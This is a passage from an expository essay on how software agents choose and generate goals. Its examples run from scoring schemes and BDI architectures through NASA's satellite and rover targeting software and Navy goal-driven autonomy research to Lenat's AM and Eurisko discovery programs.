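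1. Read the sensors and give each goal an urgency, here from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply each urgency by the goal's importance.
3. Pursue the goal with the highest score.
4. Repeat every minute.

Suppose the warehouse robot has three goals. Charging has an importance of 10, and its urgency is the square of the fraction of the battery that is empty, so it climbs steeply as the battery runs down. Delivering has an importance of 8 and an urgency of 0.8 whenever orders are waiting. Fetching empty boxes for the packers has an importance of 4, and its urgency is the fraction of the box stack that the packers have used. The battery loses one percentage point of charge a minute, and the packers use 1% of the stack a minute.

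| Minute | Battery | Charge | Deliver | Fetch boxes | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 6.4 | 2.0 | deliver |
| 10 | 40% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.4 | deliver |
| 20 | 30% | 4.9 | 6.4 | 2.8 | deliver |
| 30 | 20% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 | deliver (a tie, so no change) |
| 31 | 19% | 6.56 | 6.4 | 3.24 | charge |

The robot switches to charging at minute 31, when charging scores 10 × 0.81² = 6.56. But if each minute on the charger adds two percentage points, the battery is soon at 21%, charging scores only 6.24, and the robot drives off again. It will keep going back and forth like this all afternoon.

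The usual solution is to give the current goal a bonus. If charging gets a bonus of 3 once it has begun, the robot stays on the charger until the battery reaches 42%. But if deliveries had the same bonus, the robot would not go to charge until the battery had fallen to 3%, and it might not reach the charger. The right size for the bonus therefore depends on the goal.

The weights also contain a mistake. Fetching boxes can never score more than 4.0, so the robot will never fetch any while orders keep coming, and the packers will run out of boxes after 50 minutes. The robot uses the weights to compare goals but has no way to assess the weights themselves, so a person has to notice the idle packers and change a weight.

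The example also shows a problem with Covrigaru and Lindsay's table. The program has three separate goals, and its code does not specify that charging helps with deliveries. An engineer could instead write one utility function for orders shipped and have the program calculate when to charge. The robot might behave exactly the same way, but shipping orders would be its only top-level goal and charging would be a subgoal. So whether the robot meets their main condition can depend on how someone wrote its program, even when its behaviour is identical.

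### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Giving the current goal a bonus is a crude form of commitment. The philosopher Michael Bratman has a more developed account. He treats an intention as a partial plan that an agent has committed to carrying out, and argues that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, turned this account into a software design called the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

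*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains why such an agent needs all three parts, using a system that sets aircraft landing times as an example. The system needs beliefs because it cannot sense everything at once, since only some aircraft report the wind, and only at some moments. It also needs desires, meaning a record of its objectives and their priorities. The objectives may conflict, since it may be impossible to land one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also maximizing runway use.

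Storing the chosen plan as an intention lets the system keep to it by default and reconsider only when something important changes. The wind may change while the system is calculating a landing order or while the aircraft are following it. Recalculating after every change would use up time the system needs for acting, but if it never recalculates, it may go on with a plan that no longer works.

The program runs in a loop. In the warehouse, one turn might go like this:

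1. It reads the latest events and lists its options. A new order for a kettle triggers a stored plan for fetching kettles, provided that the plan's precondition, such as a sufficient charge, holds.
2. It deliberates, which means selecting some of the options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, it carries out that one action, such as driving to the next aisle.
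5. It collects any new events, such as a report that the shelf is empty.
6. It drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, and then those that have become impossible.

The program selects goals in step 2, but the design doesn't specify how. The robot's table of scores would be enough. Practical versions also limit the options in advance. For example, OASIS, a BDI system in trials with live radar data at Sydney airport in 1995, had stored plans for only the most fuel-efficient paths, although an aircraft could meet its landing time in many ways.

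Step 6 raises the question of when an agent should drop an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three strategies, which come apart when something goes wrong with the kettle order:

| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | The last kettle is gone | The customer cancels, but the kettle is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | it keeps trying | it delivers the kettle |
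| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can | it gives up | it delivers the kettle |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | it gives up | it gives up |

The open-minded robot gives up when the kettles run out because, under the theory, an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. The table is based on the assumption that a cancellation removes the goal, though a blind or single-minded robot would carry on anyway.

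Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. To prove that it actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true.

They do not recommend one strategy for every purpose. An agent can also mix them, for example by being open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means. In the Sydney system, the part that ordered the landings was single-minded. It kept to its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in sequence, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every landing time was still achievable, it did not recalculate, although classical decision theory would have required it to. The engineers chose both this strategy and the stored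 plans.

### A satellite that chose what to photograph

Spacecraft are a good test of goal selection because they are often out of contact with the people who would otherwise choose for them. Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite in low orbit, had about eight contacts a day of ten minutes each. From 2003 it carried the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that decided which observations to make next. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, describe how it monitored volcanoes such as Etna:

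1. Scientists sent up a list of targets.
2. A planning program called CASPER scheduled pictures of them.
3. After each picture, another program scored it for signs of activity. For volcanoes it looked for peaks in the infrared. For a freezing lake it divided the number of ice pixels by the number of ice and water pixels together.
4. If the score revealed something new, the software added the goal of taking another picture, and CASPER fitted it into the schedule.

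If there was no new activity, the software could turn to the next target in order of priority, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where much of the team worked.

CASPER also had to choose when goals conflicted. If two observations together needed more power than the satellite had, CASPER registered a conflict and tried to repair it, for example by moving or deleting one of them. It handled conflicts one at a time until none remained. It ran on about 4 million instructions a second, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 million for an ordinary desktop computer. *Heuristic Onboard Pointing Re-scheduling for an Earth Observing Spacecraft* (Chien and Troesch, 2015) reports that the software took about an hour to analyse a picture and respond. By the time the satellite retired in 2017, the software had run 1,470 observation scenarios, and 257 of them, about one in six, had triggered a response.

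### Rovers that choose their own rocks

Mars rovers have a similar problem at the end of a drive. Operators normally send commands once per Martian day, so when a rover stops somewhere new, nobody on Earth has seen what is around it. Until they have, its laser, which measures the composition of rocks from several metres away, can either go unused or fire without a chosen target, often hitting soil.

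AEGIS, another JPL program, lets the rover choose. It made its first choice on the rover Opportunity in March 2010, when it looked for rocks that were larger and darker than others, as NASA JPL's *Image Analyzed by Mars Rover for Selection of Target* (2010) records. The program finds closed outlines in a photograph, most of which are rocks, and measures each one's size, brightness, shape and position. Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, give the next steps for the rover Curiosity. Filters remove unsuitable candidates, such as rocks more than seven metres away, which are out of the laser's range. The program then ranks the rest by a score:

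f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is a measured feature. Each α is +1 if scientists want a high value and −1 if they want a low one, and each β is the feature's weight, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the scientists want large, bright rocks. They rate size and brightness from 0 to 1 and give size a weight of 1 and brightness a weight of 0.5. Rock A has size 0.9 and brightness 0.2, so it scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Rock B has size 0.6 and brightness 0.9, so it scores 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, and the rover measures B first. If the scientists prefer dark rocks, they change the brightness weight to -0.5. A then scores 0.8 and B scores 0.15, so the rover measures A first.

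This simple sum works well. Over Curiosity's last 2.5 km of driving before the 2017 results, through unexplored terrain, AEGIS picked the most desired kind of material more than 93% of the time. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) puts the expected rate without intelligent targeting at about 24%. Over the first four years, the rates were above 86% with AEGIS and below 20% without intelligent targeting, according to NASA JPL. Blind pointing is an easy standard to beat, and a comparison with geologists choosing from the same photographs would reveal more. Still, the results suggest that a narrow program can choose well in places its designers have never seen, at least when the targets are of a kind it can measure.

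The rovers' teams now rely heavily on the software. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes an 83-day stretch in which the rover Perseverance drove 2.44 km and measured 112 targets with its laser. AEGIS chose half of the targets and people chose the other half. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance, up from 170 in September 2024. At one of the targets AEGIS chose, Perseverance's laser instrument first detected silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in Jezero crater, a finding published in 2025.

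### Who sets the scoring rule

Scientists on Earth set the weights, signs and filters, and can change them every time AEGIS runs. They also decide whether to run it, and usually don't when the rover is very short of energy. On Opportunity, the software took no measurement if nothing matched what the scientists had asked for, as Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues (2012) explain in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*. On Earth Observing-1, people supplied the targets and wrote most of the tests for interesting events. Machine learning produced some later tests from pictures that experts had labelled.

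The success rates therefore measure how well AEGIS's choices match the scientists' preferences, not whether it could form good preferences of its own. Its mistakes also follow from the rule. Perseverance's standard settings favour pale bedrock, which is usually lighter than the soil around it. Where there is no bedrock and the few loose rocks are small and dark, AEGIS sometimes picks a patch of pale soil between them because it best matches the settings, though the scientists would rarely have preferred it.

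Deutsch's test for a thinking program was whether its objectives remain open to revision. The rule in AEGIS is open to revision, but people on Earth revise it. After one drive, Perseverance stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and the sun in the picture. AEGIS found few rocks in the glare and rejected them all because it could not estimate their distance reliably. For the rest of that series of drives, the operations team pointed the camera away from the west.

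## Forming new goals while running

AEGIS could rank rocks but could not generate a goal of its own, such as getting a better photograph, so Perseverance's operators had to turn the camera away from the sun. Any account of how a program generates goals has to explain where they come from, since a program does not generate a goal that a user types in.

### Coffee cups and motivated robots

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) traces where goals come from by sorting things into three tiers. An *object* is anything with features and abilities. A coffee cup, for example, is white and stable and can hold liquid. An *agent* is an object that serves a goal, which may be someone else's. When a person fills the cup with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. When someone places it upside down on a stack of papers, it becomes an agent for holding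 them in place. When nobody has a use for it, it is just an object again.

This is a far weaker sense of "agent" than the one in *Discovering Agents*, where a system must be able to adapt when the effects of its actions change. Luck and d'Inverno want a word for things that serve goals from elsewhere, and they do not think the cup really has a goal. They put most programs in this group because programs serve purposes their programmers chose.

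If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end it with their third tier, the *autonomous agent*, which has *motivations*. A motivation is a standing preference that gives rise to goals but is not itself a state to be reached. Greed, for example, does not describe a state of the world, but it can give someone the goal of robbing a bank, which does.

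Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals to attach tyres. When its power runs low, it replaces them with a goal to recharge, and if it is about to overheat, it generates a goal to pause for a while. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals itself. Unlike Covrigaru and Lindsay, they treat autonomy as all or nothing.

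The 1995 paper does not specify how a motivation produces a goal. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) describes a mechanism. Each motivation has a strength, which may be constant or vary with the robot's condition. The robot has a store of known goals and a function that estimates how well each set of goals would serve its motivations. It adopts the set that would serve them best, and a matching operation drops goals the robot would do better without.

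Suppose that each stored goal relieves one motivation and that its effect equals that motivation's current strength. The robot's day might look like this:

| Situation | Achievement | Hunger | Self-preservation | Goal adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 5 | 1 | 1 | fix a tyre |
| Battery low | 5 | 8 | 2 | recharge |
| Motors hot | 5 | 3 | 9 | pause |

This closely resembles the warehouse robot's ranking by importance and urgency. The warehouse robot keeps "charge" on its list all day with a low score, while the factory robot keeps "recharge" in a store and moves it to the list when hunger is strong enough. An observer could not tell the two designs apart. Generating a goal therefore takes no more intelligence than selecting one when a designer can foresee the need.

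Motivations also end only one of the two regresses. They explain how a goal can arise without another agent supplying it, but not who chose the motivations. Luck and d'Inverno say we can regard motivations as innate. They also allow motivations to change as the environment changes, but do not specify how.

### Goal-driven autonomy

Generating the right goal is harder when something happens that the current plan did not allow for. *Goal reasoning* is the study of programs that deliberate about their own goals, and *goal-driven autonomy* is one of its standard designs. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced this design in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010) with a program called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). They tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator for training US Navy officers in anti-submarine warfare.

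In one scenario, Iceberg, ARTUE controls a ship whose only goal at first is to carry cargo between two points. Then a severe storm comes up, lightning strikes an iceberg, and another ship starts to sink. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, describe the program's parts, and the start of the storm would take it through four steps:

1. **Notice a mismatch.** Along with each plan, the planner produces a list of what should be true after every action. ARTUE compares this list with what it observes and finds signs of a storm that are not on it.
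2. **Explain it.** ARTUE looks for a cause that would account for the difference, such as an approaching storm.
3. **Formulate a goal.** Experts have given ARTUE rules, called principles, that connect situations to goals. One might be "if a storm is approaching and a ship is exposed, get the ship to shelter". Each principle also sets the new goal's *intensity*, or importance.
4. **Manage the list.** ARTUE now has two goals, delivering the cargo and sheltering the ship. It picks the one with the higher intensity and passes it to the planner.

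When the other ship gets into trouble, ARTUE uses the same steps to add the goal of rescuing the people on board. It adopts this goal because a principle requires it. The goal is not a subgoal of the original mission, because a rescue does not help get the cargo to port.

The second step matters because the same surprise can call for different goals, or for none. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), a survey of work by Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a 19 kg underwater vehicle that ran a descendant of ARTUE on a single-core processor. While the vehicle surveyed part of Chesapeake Bay, the researchers simulated another vessel nearby. Engine noise was unexpected, but it meant only that something was in range, so the vehicle continued its survey. When it detected sonar pings, it concluded that the vessel was hostile and formed the goal of retreating to a safe point. It returned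 to its survey when the pings stopped. The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water.

*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) compared ARTUE with two programs that could not change their goals. One planned in advance and kept to its plan. The other made a new plan for the same goal whenever its expectations failed. ARTUE outperformed both in scenarios that required reasoning about unobserved objects, and in scenarios with opportunities outside its mission. For example, a program that only replans will look for another route to port in bad weather, but it won't stop for a sinking ship because that doesn't serve its original goal.

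### A planner without a list of goals

Molineaux and colleagues also reported that each of ARTUE's components was necessary to its performance. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, think this is weak evidence that programs need a separate part for goal reasoning. They point out that an engine stops working without its carburettor, even though fuel injection might have been a better design.

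Their alternative is a planner with one permanent goal, to keep penalties low. In their simulation, a navy ship protects cargo ships from submarines that it can detect only from one square away. The penalty is 1 for each move, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship, and 80 for losing one. Before each move, the planner generates 30 possible versions of the world, with submarines in different places. It tries each available move in every version, looks five steps ahead, and picks the move with the lowest average penalty.

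Suppose a submarine hits a cargo ship in 6 of the 30 imagined worlds if the navy ship stays where it is. The average cost is then 6 × 20 / 30 = 4. If the navy ship moves closer to the cargo ship, the submarine hits it in only one world, and the average cost is 1 + 20/30, or about 1.7. The navy ship therefore moves, and in effect takes on the goal of guarding the cargo ship, although the word "guard" appears nowhere in the program.

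McKenney and Ruml ran the planner three times on each of 200 random worlds. It did better than ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route, or patrolled until a cargo ship was attacked nearby. Only a version that could see every submarine did better than the planner. The planner also began to patrol without being instructed to. In one run it stayed still at first, on the assumption that there were no submarines, and changed its behaviour when two cargo ships were attacked at the same time.

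An earlier paper, *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017), shows where the "new goals" come from in such a planner. A harvester earns 50 points for bringing food to its base and loses 1 for each move. It knows of food at position 7, but some of the worlds it imagines also have food at position 0, which makes fetching that food another possible goal. The planner ranks the goals by comparing the rewards of different plans. In one test, the harvester found food at position 4 on its way to position 7 and took it straight back to base.

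Neither paper ran ARTUE on the new problems, and a small grid is much simpler than the Navy's simulator. Paredes and Ruml accept that one planner would not cope with something as large as an emergency response, and they suggest using several planners that work at different levels of detail. Still, the experiments show that a program can, without keeping a list of goals, respond to surprises much as ARTUE does.

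The planner still needs someone to decide what matters. It would rescue sailors from a sinking ship only if a designer had attached a cost to leaving them there. The designer's values are in these costs, as they are in the principles and intensities in ARTUE, and every goal the planner forms is a subgoal of keeping the costs down. The planner's practical advantage is that the designer does not need to think of each goal separately.

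### Learning which goal fits

ARTUE's principles come from experts, so it cannot respond properly to situations the experts left out. Powell and colleagues built a trainable version, T-ARTUE, which starts without principles and learns from an expert in three ways. It can ask which goal to pursue now, it can ask the expert to confirm a general rule it has worked out, and the expert can criticise its choices afterwards.

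The first time T-ARTUE meets a storm, it asks, and the expert tells it to shelter the ship. It stores this answer with a description of the whole situation, which consists of 40 to 70 facts, including the position and speed of every vessel. Usually only one to five of these facts matter, but T-ARTUE does not yet know which, so it gives them all a weight of 1. When something else unexpected happens, it looks for the most similar stored case. The basic measure of similarity is

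similarity = total weight of the stored facts that match / total weight of all the stored facts

Suppose the stored case has 50 facts, and only 10 of them match in the next storm, including the signs of a storm. The similarity is 10/50 = 0.2, so the program will probably ask the expert again. Once it has three cases with the same goal, it looks for facts they share and proposes a rule, such as "if there are signs of a storm, shelter the ship". If the expert agrees, the program adjusts the weights. If the signs of a storm keep a weight of 1 and the other 49 facts fall to 0.01 each, the same ten matches give 1.09/1.49, or about 0.73, so T-ARTUE can now recognise a storm wherever the ships are.

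Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE for 30 trials on each of two scenarios, a submarine hunt and Iceberg, and repeated the training ten times. They treated the performance of the original ARTUE, which used hand-written principles, as optimal. T-ARTUE reached 90% of that performance after 5 trials in the submarine hunt and after 15 in Iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in the hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg, where 90% of the questions came in the first ten trials.

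The "expert" in these tests was a program that always knew the right answer, so we cannot tell from the results how T-ARTUE would perform with a tired or inconsistent officer. When the expert criticised only some of T-ARTUE's mistakes, T-ARTUE learned more slowly but did nearly as well in the end. Without any criticism, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it had made a wrong assumption early on that it could not correct by asking its own questions.

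T-ARTUE learns when to adopt a goal, but it doesn't learn new kinds of goal. The expert must answer each question by choosing from a list of the kinds of goal that the planner can accept.

### What people still wrote by hand

Aha's survey shows how much of this work people still did in 2018. In the underwater vehicle, simple rules produced each goal and its priority, and the researchers had decided beforehand that retreat was the right response to sonar pings. In a disaster relief project, an expert supplied a network of goals for a team of robots. In *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, Roberts, Vattam and colleagues (2014) divide the life of a goal into stages, from formulating it to finishing or dropping it, and note that in many systems the designers fix the first stage in advance, so that a certain observation triggers a certain goal.

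A program that changes its own goals can perform well even when people write parts of it by hand. Aha's most elaborate example flies drones alongside a human pilot in simulated long-range air combat. It watches for seven kinds of surprise, including incoming missiles, low fuel and easy targets, and uses hand-written rules to decide whether to change its goal. Experts also wrote the templates for its plans. In 200 simulated battles of four aircraft against four, it won 165 and lost 5 against a program that former fighter pilots had helped to design. Because the two programs differed in many ways, a more useful comparison is with a version of the same program that had simpler components throughout, against which the full program won 127 battles and lost 50.

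According to Aha, if designers could specify the right goal for every situation, a program would only need to look it up. Goal reasoning is for environments where designers can't do this. Yet the systems in his survey mostly have partial lookup tables, which work in the situations their rules cover. Aha calls the full task of building goal-reasoning agents "AI-complete", meaning as hard as creating artificial intelligence in general, because the agents would need a comprehensive grasp of their situation. This supports the claim that choosing goals well in an open world takes general intelligence, but it is an expert's judgment, not an experimental result. The underwater vehicle does show that a narrow program can generate some goals.

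Language models may be able to replace some of the hand-written rules, since they have general knowledge about things like storms and sinking ships. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), a language model controls a robot in a repeating loop. It writes a plan in ordinary language, carries it out with the robot's tools, checks its progress, and tries to recover when something unexpected happens. It relies on a summary of the sensor readings, and people can give it new information by talking to it during the task.

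People still write a good deal for this robot, including the domain knowledge, basic assumptions and operating constraints in its prompt. Some of this would have been written as rules in ARTUE. The paper, subtitled "Flexible but still Fragile", describes handling unexpected events safely while keeping to a plan as "still rather hard in practice". Even if such robots come to handle surprises much better than ARTUE, that will not show that a narrow program could do the same, because the language model has broad knowledge.

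### Whether the goals are really new

Covrigaru and Lindsay accept that a program's initial structure in some way determines every goal it creates, but they don't think this rules out autonomy. A critic could object on the same grounds that ARTUE never forms a new goal, because its programmers already put all its goals into the program.

The objection is convincing for Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot, which takes its goals from a store. It is less convincing for ARTUE. A principle about sheltering ships applies to any ship, and Powell and colleagues describe the set of goals available in a given situation as infinite, so nobody can have listed them all beforehand. ARTUE's goals also depend on events as well as code. The code determines which goal would follow from each possible series of events, but two copies of ARTUE will form different goals if one meets a storm and the other meets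 a submarine.

The code and the events together determine the goal, as a critic could point out, but they also determine everything else the program does. If nothing determined by earlier conditions could be new, no deterministic system would ever produce anything new. Yet when a program multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, we would still say that it has worked out a new product, even though its code and the two numbers determine the answer.

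This standard may also rule out new goals in people. Suppose a woman driving home sees a crash and decides to stop and help. She had no such goal a minute earlier, so in the ordinary sense she has formed a new one. Yet her genes, her upbringing and the sight of the crash may fully account for it. If that means her goal isn't new, people don't form new goals either, and the objection fails to separate them from programs. The objection would be no stronger if human brains were not deterministic, because a random event in the woman's brain would not make the decision any more her own.

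A better version of the objection is about foresight. Aha's team decided that the underwater vehicle should retreat from sonar pings, so in a plain sense the goal was theirs. Nobody decided in advance that the woman should stop at that crash, or wrote a rule for her about crashes. This difference is real, but it does not hold for every narrow program. McKenney and Ruml gave their ship costs and a model of how submarines behave, and it started patrolling although they had never programmed it to patrol.

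The critic can also object that the language ARTUE's planner uses limits its possible goals, while a person's range of possible goals grows as the person learns new concepts. A small child cannot want to become an accountant before learning what one is. ARTUE can't form the goal of apologising to the port for a late delivery unless someone adds apologies to its planner's language. Determinism doesn't cause this limit, since a child's brain could be entirely deterministic and still acquire the concept of an accountant. To overcome it, a program would have to create new concepts and form goals about them.

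## Deciding what is worth investigating: AM and Eurisko

Programs that create concepts and form goals about them have existed since 1976. Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote one called AM to explore elementary mathematics. It began with sets and no concept of a number, and went on to investigate prime numbers.

Lenat (1976) explains in his thesis *AM* that the program had no target to reach, so it could never succeed or fail in any absolute sense. Its only aim was to keep working on the most interesting tasks it could find. Its final goal was therefore to increase a quantity, interestingness, which it measured using rules Lenat wrote.

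### How AM picked its next task

AM started with 115 concepts, such as "set", "union" and "equality". Each was a record with about 25 slots, mostly blank, for things like its definition, its examples and its "worth", a number from 0 to 1,000. A typical task was to fill in or check one slot of one concept, such as finding examples of sets. At any moment AM had about 4,000 blank slots it could try to fill, but Lenat estimated that an observer would usually find only about six of the possible tasks reasonable.

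To find those few, AM used about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Each heuristic has a condition and a list of actions, which can fill in a slot, create a concept or propose a task. A heuristic that proposes a task must also supply a reason for it, with a rating from 0 to 1,000. AM put the proposed tasks on a list called the agenda and worked on the one with the highest priority.

For example, one heuristic applies to tests that almost nothing passes. AM tried the test "these two lists are equal" on 244 random pairs, and only two passed. Following the heuristic, AM then proposed looking for a more general version of the test, because a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. It rated this reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242 / 2 = 363.

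The priority of a task depends on its reasons and on what the task is about:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Each R is the rating of one reason. A is the worth of the kind of action, such as checking, F is the worth of the slot, and C is the worth of the concept. If the first part comes to more than 1, AM counts it as 1. Lenat works through the task "check the examples of primes":

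1. The task has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. Their squares add up to 420,000, and the square root of that is about 648. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.648.
2. Checking is worth 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800. The second part is 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 700 + 0.5 × 800 = 630.
3. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408.

If another heuristic then proposed the same task for a new reason rated 300, the squared ratings would total 510,000 and the priority would rise to about 450. The priority also determined how long AM could spend on a task, with a priority of 408 allowing about 41 seconds of processor time.

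The formula was a first guess that Lenat kept because it worked well enough. The reasons AM added up were English sentences that it did not understand and could only check for exact matches with other sentences. Lenat wrote every rule for rating a reason, and AM could not write new ones.

### From equality to prime numbers

The steps that led AM to prime numbers show how much this method could achieve. *Results* (1976), the thesis chapter on what AM did, lists the tasks in one good run, and the first four steps below come from that list. The last three come from a more detailed record of another run.

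1. AM had great difficulty finding examples of equal structures, so it looked for looser versions of equality. One of these was "has the same size as".
2. It looked for a standard form that all structures of the same size would share. It got one by replacing every element with the same symbol, so that any collection of three things became (T T T). These standard forms were its numbers.
3. It applied the operations it already had to these numbers. Pooling (T T) with (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which is addition. It arrived at multiplication by several different routes, and when the results turned out to be the same, it gave multiplication a high worth.
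4. It reversed multiplication to get all the ways of factoring a number. From this it defined the divisors of a number.
5. It found 26 examples of divisors. For instance, the divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6.
6. A heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and made a new concept for each of these two groups.
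7. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, so AM looked at their square roots, which all had exactly two divisors. For example, 49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, and its square root, 7, has the divisors 1 and 7. AM calculated that the chance of a coincidence was below one in a thousand. It raised its interest rating for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and for numbers with three divisors from 200 to 700.

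The user then told AM to call the numbers with two divisors "primes". AM had just rated the squares of these numbers higher, and nothing in its record marked the primes as the more important discovery.

AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It also produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and predicted that this would be "cute but useless". AM had defined primes using divisors, and a rule attached to the new concept favoured conjectures that linked primes to multiplication or division, rather than to addition as Goldbach's does.

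A typical run lasted about 200 tasks and an hour of processor time, and left AM with about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of time. AM proved nothing, because it had no concept of proof. It found no previously unknown mathematics on its own, though it led Lenat to study numbers with unusually many divisors, which were new to him. AM also failed to pursue some promising ideas. It defined exponentiation but dropped it after finding no obvious properties.

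### Tampering with the scores

A sceptic might suspect that Lenat had tuned the numbers until primes came out. He tested this by changing parts of the program and running it again:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept begins with a worth of 200 | the same major discoveries in the same order, at first about three times as slowly |
| Every concept, old or new, stays at 200 permanently | a delay that grows as the run goes on, with bursts of progress between leaps to unrelated topics |
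| AM picks at random from the top 20 tasks | about three times as much processor time for each major discovery, with topics dropped halfway |
| AM picks at random from the whole agenda, never discards a task, and starts with every worth at 200 | at least a hundred times slower |
| Priority depends only on the number of reasons | tasks with several poor reasons displace tasks with one good reason |
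| Lenat removes "equality" | AM never finds numbers |
| Lenat adds "Cartesian product", the set of all pairs from two sets | AM finds multiplication sooner and explores it for longer |

These results are evidence that the worth numbers were not finely tuned. AM could start with the wrong numbers because it corrected them as it worked. Overrated concepts proved boring, and underrated ones waited longer for a turn and then rose. The random-agenda experiment suggests that the ranking mattered a great deal, although the experiment changed three things at once.

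AM did less well without equality, spending that run on variations of lists and sets and producing many boring results. *Results* describes the program as "minimally competent", because it looked much less intelligent if anything was taken away.

In another experiment, Lenat added definitions from plane geometry, including points, lines, angles and triangles, but no new heuristics. AM found congruent and similar triangles. It also kept rediscovering a relation that Lenat knew no common name for, between two triangles that share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it. So at least some of the heuristics worked in a field he had not written them for, though a person had to supply its basic concepts.

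Lenat did not systematically test the heuristics. He removed concepts and scrambled priorities, but he put off removing heuristics until AM was more developed. This left a gap in the evidence, because the thesis presents the heuristics as the source of the program's ability.

### Why AM stalled

AM's performance got worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. Lenat's explanation is that AM kept creating new concepts but could create hardly any heuristics for working with them. He describes heuristics as "compiled hindsight". Advice such as "look at extreme cases" applies almost anywhere, but mathematicians who work on numbers for years also learn which questions about numbers tend to be fruitful. AM had no way to learn this. It dismissed Goldbach's conjecture because of one of the few rules it made for a new concept, which it produced by filling in a template.

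AM's priorities only ordered the tasks that its heuristics proposed, so once the heuristics had no good tasks left to propose, the task at the top of the agenda was merely the best of a poor list. Just before it found Goldbach's conjecture, AM printed a warning that no task on its agenda had an interest value above 200.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated each heuristic as a concept like any other, with its own slots and its own worth. Heuristics could therefore examine, change and test other heuristics. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, follows one attempt:

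1. A heuristic called H12 had often been useful. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had succeeded many times, so Eurisko put that task on an agenda.
2. H12 had a quick preliminary test made up of several conditions joined by "and". Eurisko made a copy and replaced "and" with "or".
3. The copy passed the preliminary test much more often than H12, but it was no more often of any real use. Eurisko deleted it.
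4. Eurisko wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.
5. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and kept a record of how it did. That rule and a variant of one other became permanent.

For years, most attempts of this kind had failed. Lenat's first versions stored each heuristic as two blocks of code, one for the condition and one for the actions, and some blocks ran to more than a page. Almost any change to such a block broke it. He gradually divided the code among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to three. Changes to these short pieces, each with a known purpose, were much more likely to work.

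Eurisko made little progress in mathematics, where AM had stalled. After about 500 hours, it had considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to sets or numbers. Lenat thought this might be because people had already explored elementary mathematics so thoroughly, or because he had represented it too traditionally.

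### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known results came from a war game called Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A fleet can have up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 features to choose, such as armour, weapons and fuel, so no computer could try every design.

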